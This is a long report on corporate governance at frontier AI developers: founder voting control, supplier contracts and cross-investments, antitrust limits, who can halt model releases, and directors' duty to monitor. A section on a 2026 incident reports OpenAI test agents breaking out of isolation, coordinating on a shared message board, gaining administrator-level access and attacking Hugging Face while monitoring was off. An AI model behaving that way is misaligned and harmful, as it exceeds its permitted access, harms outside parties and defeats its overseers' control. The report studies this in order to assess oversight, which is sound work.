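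Texas lets a company ask a court to rule at the outset on whether a committee's members are independent. If the court finds that they are, a later challenger needs new facts. A company might want such a ruling before the public knows much about how the talks went. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told The Korea Times that Tesla's move to Texas makes the result of a lawsuit harder to predict.

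Tesla's shareholders have the strongest check. Musk said that holders of half of all Tesla shares must approve, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If his own shares count, he needs the holders of about another 30%. Small investors own an estimated 20% of Tesla and many of them admire him, so the large funds would have less influence than at most companies.

### Evidence on extra votes and expiry dates

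Research on founder control mostly measures share value. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied American companies with two classes of shares between 1994 and 2002. Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the stock and less when they held more of the votes. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie examined how insider control might harm shareholders. As the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership widened, chief executives earned more and companies made more acquisitions that cost shareholders money.

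Musk's main conflict arises because he has stakes of different sizes in companies that trade with and buy one another. The studies' measure doesn't capture this. By that measure he is the least worrying of these founders, since he owns nearly half of SpaceX and bears nearly half of its losses. Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes is 4.5 times his share of its stock.

Other studies have found results more favourable to founders. *Recapitalization of One Class of Common Stock into Dual-Class* (2006), by Valentin Dimitrov and Prem Jain, followed 178 American companies that switched from one share class to two between 1979 and 1998. The companies' shares beat comparable investments by about 23% over the next four years. Jay Ritter's figures on technology listings are also favourable, though neither result proves that founder control was the cause.

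Company age may explain part of the disagreement. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compares American listings since 1980. Companies with two classes of shares started out more highly valued than similar companies with one, but the advantage shrank as they aged. That suggests a founder's vision is worth most early on, when outsiders understand the business least.

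A sunset clause ends the extra votes after a set time or event. In a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, said his staff had compared 157 companies that listed with two classes of stock over about 15 years. Slightly fewer than half had sunset clauses. Valuations in the two groups differed little two years after listing, but after seven or more years, the companies without sunset clauses traded at a significant discount to the others. The sample of older companies was small, and founders who accept a sunset clause may run their companies differently anyway, so the clause itself may not have caused the gap.

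An average is also weak evidence about any single company. A seven-year limit would have ended the extra votes of Google's founders in 2011 and Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta in 2019. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and both Google and Meta are much larger now than when their limits would have taken effect.

### Patience and accountability

Supporters of founder control argue that public investors punish spending that takes years to pay off. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, credits Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders with using extra votes to fund decade-long bets that paid off, but adds that such control has entrenched failure in many other cases. A good long-term bet and an entrenched failure can be hard to tell apart while the money is being spent. In 2025, for example, Meta spent about $21 billion, or 18% of its costs, on its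 virtual- and augmented-reality division, Reality Labs, and ordinary shareholders might well have stopped that spending.

Like Anthropic's structure, founder control could also keep shareholders from blocking a costly safety delay. But the founder at Meta or SpaceX can just as easily rush a release, and neither the directors nor the shareholders can overrule the decision. None of the studies measured harm to outsiders, so the evidence does not show whether founders tend to delay releases for safety or rush them.

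Three days before SpaceX listed, the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) set out the investors' side in a letter to Musk and the board. The Council accepted that founder-led companies can create substantial value, but asked SpaceX to:

- sell a single class of stock with one vote per share or, failing that, end the extra votes within seven years unless each class votes to extend them;
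- appoint a substantially independent board with fully independent committees, and either an independent chair or a lead director with real powers;
- drop forced arbitration, the ban on class actions and the 3% thresholds;
- have independent directors review deals with Musk's other companies, and narrow his freedom to take business opportunities elsewhere.

The Council also objected to the timetable for insiders' share sales. Federal law gives buyers a strong claim over false statements in a prospectus, but only if they can trace their shares to that offering. Once insiders' older shares mix with the new ones, tracing becomes practically impossible. SpaceX let some insiders sell from about two months after the listing instead of the usual six, so buyers would lose that protection sooner. The loss matters more at SpaceX because its bylaws leave buyers few other ways to sue.

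On a Tesla earnings call in July 2025, Musk said he wanted enough votes to steer the company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". SpaceX's charter places no such limit on his control.

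## Suppliers and investors that also hold shares or board access

Alphabet can pay for its AI models out of Google's advertising income and run them in Google's own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic buy most of their computing power from other companies. Several of those suppliers also own shares in the two developers, finance them, sell their models and compete with them. No supplier can elect a director at either developer, so their influence comes mostly from contracts.

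A board approves a supply contract once, but the contract limits the company's choices for years. Directors can later vote to delay a model, but the company must still pay for the idle computers, and an investor can withhold money until the company has met the conditions for receiving it.

### Influence without a vote

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The FTC blacked out many names and terms, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership has a certain clause but not which one. The table combines the report's findings with later evidence.

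| Channel | Example | Evidence that it affected a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto or consultation | At least one cloud company got advance notice of its AI partner's important decisions | OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure in 2025 |
| Financing conditions | Anthropic must meet conditions to draw further money from Google | No known refusal |
| Delivery milestones | AMD's duty to buy Anthropic stock grows as Anthropic deploys its chips | AMD paid half early |
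| Observer seat | Microsoft at OpenAI, 2023–24 | No public record of what the observer did |
| Exclusivity or parity | One developer could not launch a model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it | No known change to a release date |
| Information | Cloud companies saw their partners' finances and customer numbers | One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs |

The parity clause affects safety most directly. A cautious developer might want to offer a new model only through its own service at first, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model quickly. The clause rules out this gradual release because the developer must launch on the partner's cloud at the same time, though it can still delay the launch on both.

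Access to information mainly affects competition. One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future AI infrastructure needs. Another document described employees whom one partner had placed at the other as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. FTC staff also found that companies had used their consultation rights to varying degrees, so having such a right is weak evidence that a company has used it to apply pressure.

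### Anthropic's suppliers at the listing

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N stock. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, seven technology companies, including Google, bought $26 billion of the same stock in a private sale at the offer price. The amounts below come from Zinner, except Nvidia's, which comes from Sostav's Russian-language report *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*. The last row is the remainder.

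| Buyer | Amount | Role in Anthropic's business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $10 billion | Sells it chips and cloud services, resells Claude, competes with it |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | Makes chips it uses |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Makes chips it uses |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion | Supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay the rent on it |
| Microsoft, Micron and TSMC Partners | About $2.5 billion together | Microsoft sells it cloud services and resells Claude; the other two make memory and chips for the industry |

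Google's share purchase at Anthropic's listing reduced the amount Anthropic could still borrow from Google. Before the sale, Anthropic could ask Google for up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions, by issuing convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that a March agreement also gave Google the option to buy up to $10 billion of stock at the listing, with any purchase reducing the available notes by the same amount. Google used the option in full, buying about 120 million shares at $83 each.

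| | Before the purchase | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash Anthropic had received from this commitment | $0 | $10 billion |
| Further money it could request, subject to conditions | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Google's purchase gave Anthropic half of the promised $20 billion early and without conditions, but no extra money. It raised Google's stake but reduced its leverage, because Google can now withhold only $10 billion if Anthropic fails to meet the conditions. AMD's $2.5 billion also counts toward an earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock. Suppliers had therefore already promised $12.5 billion of the $26 billion.

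Much more money is due to flow the other way. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*). It must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less than it promised. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) adds about $161 billion of equipment leases related to Broadcom, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

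Zinner puts all of Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before the listing was $16.8 billion, about $67 billion a year at that rate. Without growth, the bills for the coming year would exceed its sales, even before payroll. The $117 billion it expects to keep from the share sales would cover a shortfall for a while, so it could afford to postpone a model by some months. But the bills give every director a reason to keep releasing models, even if no supplier asks them to.

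Anthropic also depends on its suppliers for customers. In the first half of 2026, 48% of its revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. These companies bill the customers, keep a fee and can see Anthropic's prices. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that its reliance on a few partners could cause conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

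*Anthropic-SpaceX compute deal shows how tokens are taking over the economy* (Albergotti, 2026) recounts that Musk openly reserved the right for SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, to withdraw if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The programmer Simon Willison commented that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. Such a right could restrain a reckless developer, but Musk also owns a competitor, though there is no sign that he has tried to use the right. Anthropic is less exposed here than elsewhere because it can cancel most of the deal, worth up to $84.5 billion, on 90 days' notice.

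### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. It also gained broad rights to OpenAI's technology. After OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". These rights and the computers made his offer to hire OpenAI's staff much more credible, because the staff could have continued much the same work at Microsoft.

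Microsoft held an observer seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit from November 2023 until July 2024. It told OpenAI that it no longer needed the seat because the new board had made progress, while news reports linked the decision to scrutiny from competition authorities. Microsoft could no longer hear directors deliberate, but a spokesperson said it would continue to receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its main partners and investors.

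Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI have affected OpenAI's decisions more visibly than Microsoft's board observer seat did. In July 2025, OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of the coding startup Windsurf fell through. Bloomberg reported that one obstacle was Microsoft's right to OpenAI's intellectual property, which would have extended to Windsurf's technology. That right made the deal unattractive to the seller, so Microsoft could affect the purchase without a vote on it.

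OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent for its October 2025 restructuring. In the accompanying agreement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 but gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft also changed who decides whether OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence. Until then the nonprofit's board decided, and Microsoft's licence did not cover such a system, so the board could have withheld OpenAI's most powerful technology from its largest investor. The new terms extended Microsoft's rights to models built after artificial general intelligence is reached, subject to safety safeguards, and required an independent panel to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached it. An outside panel may judge the question more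 fairly than a board whose company would gain from the answer. Still, this is a documented case of a nonprofit board losing a power in a negotiation with a supplier. The two companies have renegotiated their terms several times, so these clauses may not last.

### When the customer also owns part of the supplier

OpenAI made large chip deals with Broadcom, Nvidia, AMD and others in 2025, according to Lider's *AI utrka u gigavatima*. The Nvidia deal combined chip sales with a claim on OpenAI's shares for Nvidia, while the AMD deal gave OpenAI a claim on AMD's shares.

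Nvidia said in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies did not complete the deal in that form, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round. In the same round, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, with $15 billion at the start and the rest subject to conditions.

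AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages as it deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price rises. The last batch requires a share price of $600, which would make all 160 million shares worth $96 billion. If OpenAI's directors slowed its data centre construction, they would risk losing some of these shares.

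Each side of such a deal can point to the other as evidence of its own prospects. The FTC's staff used the term "circular spending" for a related pattern, in which the developer has to spend a large part of a cloud company's investment on that company's services. By then, Google had publicly reported investments of $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams handled investments and cloud contracts, but internal documents from several companies suggested that those companies saw the two as linked. One company noted that it could resell the computers or use them itself if its partner failed.

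### Investors' seats and Jay Kreps's departure

Amazon has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board. Yasmin Razavi held the outside investors' one seat before the listing, and her firm supplies no computing power. Under the charter in force in October 2026, the board could issue new stock by a simple majority, so Razavi could not block an issue. But if she did not approve certain issues, such as a new employee option plan, anti-dilution provisions took effect, according to loops. Such provisions normally let existing investors convert their preferred stock into more shares, which shifts more of the dilution to other shareholders. loops expected an unpublished investors' rights agreement to give her further powers.

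Jay Kreps resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026, and neither he nor Anthropic is known to have given a public reason. When he joined, Anthropic praised his experience with data infrastructure at Confluent, where he was chief executive. In December 2025 IBM agreed to buy Confluent for about $11 billion. IBM sells its own AI models and builds Claude into some of its software, so an IBM executive would have divided loyalties on Anthropic's board. That conflict of interest could explain his resignation, but this is an inference from the timing.

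### What competition law forbids

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law of 1914, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. It applies when each has more than roughly $50 million in capital, with exceptions where their competing sales are small. Violations do not require proof of harm. A director who was eligible when chosen generally has a year to resolve an overlap that arises later, for example because one company enters the other's market. The person usually resolves the overlap by leaving one of the boards.

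Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, served on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest, shortly after ChatGPT made the two companies more obvious competitors. Musk's suit against OpenAI later included a Section 8 claim. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department told the court that a resignation does not automatically end such a claim and that companies cannot evade Section 8 by appointing a board observer. They took no position on whether anyone had violated it.

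The same question could arise at SpaceX, where the director Donald Harrison is a senior executive at Google. The answer would depend partly on whether a board elected or chose him for his Google post, since Section 8 counts only such people as officers, and on how much of the two companies' sales overlap. Section 8 does not apply to Amazon's position at Anthropic, because Amazon has no one on Anthropic's board.

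American law requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities before large stock purchases, but it also exempts shares that cannot vote for directors. Buying such shares can still be illegal if it substantially lessens competition, but the authorities may have to discover the problem themselves.

The FTC's January 2025 staff report listed three risks: cloud companies might limit other developers' access to computing power, developers might find it costly to change suppliers, and partners might exploit confidential information. It did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the announcement that the partnerships could create lock-in. Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He became chairman three days later.

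Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic through their partnership. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019, but not control. It therefore had no merger to investigate in either case. Google had fewer rights than Microsoft, which suggests that limiting an investor's rights does limit its influence. But the decision on Google predates Anthropic's much larger commitments of 2026.

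Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia now have investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Lee Hepner argues in the newsletter BIG that such ties may weaken the incentive to compete on price and could spread one company's troubles through the sector. The Russian-language summary *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026) adds that cross-investments do not prove that companies deliberately avoid competing.

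### How far non-voting shares help

Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, so they cannot use their shares to choose directors. This protects Anthropic if either company disagrees with its mission. The founders could currently outvote both companies even if their stock carried votes, so the protection would matter more if the founder share ended.

Class N also has votes where the law requires them, and Delaware gives a class its own vote on charter amendments that would change its rights for the worse. Shortly before the listing, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* put Amazon's share of the class at 33.9% and Google's at 31.6%. On those figures, the two companies could together block such an amendment, but they could not use this power to direct Anthropic's business.

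A stake in a customer gives a supplier only a small incentive to treat that customer well. If Amazon charged Anthropic an extra $1 billion, its 14.6% stake would lose roughly $146 million in value. If Amazon had converted all its notes, it would have held 23.8% of the company and the loss would be about $238 million. Either way, Amazon would come out at least $760 million ahead.

Having several suppliers protects Anthropic better. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell it computing capacity, so no single supplier can stop its work entirely. Amazon has also built a large data centre campus around Anthropic's needs and would have to find another use for it if their arrangement ended. But moving a model between different kinds of chips takes time and engineering work, and minimum payments make it expensive to leave even a bad supplier.

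Section 144 of Delaware's corporate law does not require special approval of Anthropic's $110 billion contract with Amazon, because Amazon has no director at Anthropic and too few votes to count as a controlling stockholder. Anthropic could require its independent directors to review such contracts, and could negotiate clauses that suspend minimum payments and delivery deadlines when the board delays a model for safety reasons. Suppliers would charge for such a clause, since they have to pay for the data centers either way. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such a clause.

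## Who can stop a model release

The decision to release a model rarely starts with the directors. Employees test the model, a small internal group or a few specialists judge the results, and an executive approves or refuses the release. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have each trained a model that early tests suggest could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon.

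### The model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two danger levels, High and Critical. The hypothetical model would be rated High, so OpenAI would need adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model, such as one that could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, needs safeguards even during development.

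OpenAI employees run automated tests and summarise the results in a Capabilities Report. For a model rated High, they also write a Safeguards Report on how harm could happen, what protects against it and how much risk remains. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can ask for deeper tests, including by outside experts. It then recommends a release, more evidence or stronger safeguards.

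"The CEO or a person designated by them" makes the final decision and is responsible for "accepting any residual risks". The same person appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Altman or his delegate could therefore release the model against the group's advice, but this would be hard to hide, because OpenAI has promised to document the group's reasoning and give employees a summary on request. That gives the advice some weight, since OpenAI's staff forced the board to back down in 2023.

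People outside OpenAI disagree with the company about who does the testing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. The clause does not require a vote by directors.

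### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board is the main check on the chief executive's decision. Under the framework, it can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI goes further by letting the SSC require changes to a model or halt its release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. SSC members may consider only the mission when they do so. Delaware obtained a similar commitment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* reports that it also lets the committee take time to resolve ambiguities.

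In September 2024, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management, it named four members:

- Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs it;
- Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023;
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the US National Security Agency;
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

Kolter was the only member who was not also a director of the business after the 2025 restructuring. As an observer on its board, he receives any extra safety information that its directors get. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that sells computing power to OpenAI, so a long halt to OpenAI's growth could cost him money.

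OpenAI has not published the committee's quorum and voting rules or the September 2024 resolution that gave the committee its powers. Under Delaware's default rules, three of the four members would be a quorum, and two of those three could halt a release. If all four attended, a halt would take three votes.

A 2–2 tie on the committee blocks a release if every release needs the committee's approval, but allows it if the committee only has the power to halt releases. California's agreement mentions both an "effective approval right" and an authority to halt releases, and leaves the details to a contract between the Foundation and the business. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that monitors the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the wording, because outsiders do not know which decisions need the committee's approval.

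The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony that it formally requested two delays. He added that on many other occasions it had asked for more data before its "final review", which also caused delays. A final review before launch suggests that the committee acts more as an approver of releases than as a body that intervenes only in emergencies. But Kolter did not say which models it had delayed or for how long. By his account, management has never refused a request, so it is unclear what would happen if it did.

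The Foundation's other directors could get around the committee by replacing members, since a board normally chooses who sits on its committees. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the business's board. The Foundation's board must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and it cannot appoint a director of the business as the committee's chair, but neither rule stops it from replacing other members.

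### The model at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the same decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is a member of staff who oversees the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and checks major contracts against it. Co-founder Jared Kaplan took the job in October 2024. If he still holds it, both people who approve the hypothetical model are members of the Founder LLC. The policy does not cover what happens if they disagree, or who can remove the officer.

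Anthropic's experts test the model and write a risk assessment, which other employees check for weaknesses. The main document is the Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's public models together and is published every three to six months. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, it also publishes an analysis of that model. The chief executive and the officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to deploy or develop the model further.

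The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism after the two executives have approved the decision. They must approve the report themselves only when a major role in the decision is played by a marginal-risk argument, which holds that a release adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists this requirement among the additional oversight commitments that Anthropic makes in special cases.

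Here the trustees have a veto, which they lack over almost everything else the company does. But the executives who want to go ahead also write the case for doing so, and could play down how much that case relies on what competitors are doing. The rule also applies to the Risk Report, so it is less clear what happens to a model released between two reports.

The Trust's other powers are weaker but useful. Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, the trustees have been entitled to regular briefings, can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic. They get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the model may already be on sale when their criticism arrives. Anthropic has said it will try to have reviews finished before the board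 and the Trust look at the report.

It now matters more who at Anthropic decides whether to delay a model, because the company has loosened its policy. Earlier versions committed it to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would determine the pace of development. It still commits to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. In most other circumstances, the policy leaves the decision to executives and explicitly allows them to pause whenever they see fit.

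The policy gives the board's safety and risk committee (Narasimhan and Liddell in October, according to KSL) no role in approving a release. Anthropic also has no agreement with an attorney general guaranteeing the committee the power to halt one. The full board could still stop a release because it has authority over the executives. But Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he saw no requirement in the prospectus to send such questions to the board. The policy only partly fills this gap, and a board majority can rewrite it after consulting the Trust.

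The table follows the model through both companies. The votes needed to replace a chief executive assume that no seat is vacant.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests it | Employees, sometimes with outside experts | Employees, sometimes with outside experts |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the chief executive | Internal experts and reviewers |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
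| Whom they must tell | The SSC has access to the process and can demand reports | The board and the Trust, after approval; the Trust also gets regular briefings |
| Who can stop it | The SSC; the board | The board; also the Trust if the case relies on marginal risk |
| Who can replace the chief executive | Six of the business's eight nonemployee directors, or a Foundation majority that first replaces those directors | Four of seven directors |

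OpenAI gives directors a clearer right to intervene before a release, while Anthropic requires a second executive to approve it. For the hypothetical model, the SSC's power is probably the stronger safeguard because its members' jobs do not depend on the chief executive, but it relies on part-time directors noticing a problem in time.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) for the release of a model that reaches a critical capability level. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate. An earlier version gave examples of such bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. These bodies are made up of employees.

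Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) leaves release decisions to a leadership team that it does not name. The team can approve a release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. The framework calls for Meta to stop development if it cannot reduce a risk it rates as critical. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives employees responsibility for particular risks and allows a system to be shut down temporarily in an emergency.

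None of these three documents gives a committee of directors the power to halt a release. The directors of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX can still intervene under ordinary company law, but at Meta and SpaceX they could lose their seats if the founder disagreed. A Google executive who wanted to release the hypothetical model would have to persuade colleagues on an internal council and then answer to Sundar Pichai, whom Alphabet's board can dismiss.

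### OpenAI's directors and the Hugging Face attack

The events of 2026 tested these arrangements because OpenAI's models did the damage before anyone had proposed to release them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. Only OpenAI's staff used the model mainly responsible. The SSC could have intervened, since its remit includes model development, but it usually reviews a model when a release is proposed.

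The table combines the coalition's chronology with the companies' announcements.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Known part played by directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12 | OpenAI's agents, meant to be isolated, start using a shared message board | None |
| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to the tests but advise that stopping them "was not required" | None |
| July 4–7 | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI patches it and resumes cyber tests | None |
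| July 21 | OpenAI reveals that its models attacked Hugging Face, and announces a review | SSC oversees the review |
| August | OpenAI pauses some work on a new model, Astra, and its largest training run | None |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the training run | None |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity | None |
| November 18 | OpenAI reports that it has held back another model, GPT‑6.1 Astra | None |
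| November 30 | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | None |

Companies seldom publish what their boards discuss, so directors may have acted even where the last column is "None". Still, employees made every known decision in the weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the message board or the crashed server. If nobody did, the committee had no reason to use its power to stop the tests.

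OpenAI (2026) announced that the SSC would oversee the review, with help from outside advisers, and a spokesperson repeated this in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A full review would have to ask whether the committee had received the warnings, so the committee would be overseeing an inquiry into its own performance. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations, separately studied how the agents had behaved, but not the directors' part.

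OpenAI published its technical report in August. Senator Josh Hawley then opened an inquiry, complaining that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Axios. He said it was reckless of OpenAI not to act more drastically once researchers knew the agents had gone rogue.

The attack also exposed a gap between OpenAI's framework and what the company did. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models with reinforcement learning (training by reward), which takes roughly 20% extra computing. A company that cared only about speed would probably have chosen a safeguard that used less computing.

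### How the Critical rating worked in practice

Astra was the first model to test the strictest rule in OpenAI's framework. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to write that standard before any model reached that level, but it had not done so.

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and it disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused some training and testing. On August 18, it set out stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It restarted its largest training run ten days later and confirmed Astra's rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

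OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule, since it slowed down, specified new safeguards and then continued. The coalition replies that the company improvised those safeguards under pressure, when the framework was meant to settle them in advance. That criticism is fair, but the framework's threshold still gave staff a reason to stop that did not depend on proving that Astra would cause harm.

Under the April 2025 framework, Altman or his delegate would have decided whether the new safeguards were good enough, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the SSC could have objected. OpenAI has described the pauses as company decisions and has not publicly credited the SSC with any of them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It added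 that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the SSC. "May" could be loose drafting, but read literally it makes the review optional, whereas the April 2025 framework requires it for every covered release.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking it, but the coalition found that it omits some of the older framework's promises, such as the rule on halting development and the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The promises that matter most in a dispute over a dangerous model may therefore be the hardest to enforce.

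### Who decided on Anthropic's training delay

Dario Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Smaller experiments continued. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

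Public accounts do not show who made the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have made it without a vote by the board or the Trust. The Trust's regular briefings must cover model training, so the trustees should have heard about the delay, but the policy does not specify whether they had to be told before the decision. Directors may well have discussed it, since delaying the next model affects revenue and the company had listed its shares eleven days earlier. But there is no public record of a vote by the board, its safety and risk committee or the trustees.

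The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's executives will sometimes slow down even when this disadvantages the company. It is only weak evidence about the board and Trust, which are meant to restrain those executives. These bodies matter when the chief executive wants to release a model and others do not, and nothing made public in 2026 shows either body in that position.

### Directors' legal duty to monitor

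Directors who never hear about a danger can still be liable for not trying to find out. The Delaware rule goes back to *In re Caremark* (1996), where the Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings important information to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Under that decision, directors act in bad faith, and so breach their duty of loyalty, if they completely fail to set up a reporting system or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides.

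Courts look hardest at risks that are central to the business. The *Marchand* suit over contaminated ice cream later settled for $60 million. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let Boeing shareholders sue over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. That suit settled for $237.5 million. Model safety is arguably as central to a frontier AI developer as aircraft safety is to Boeing.

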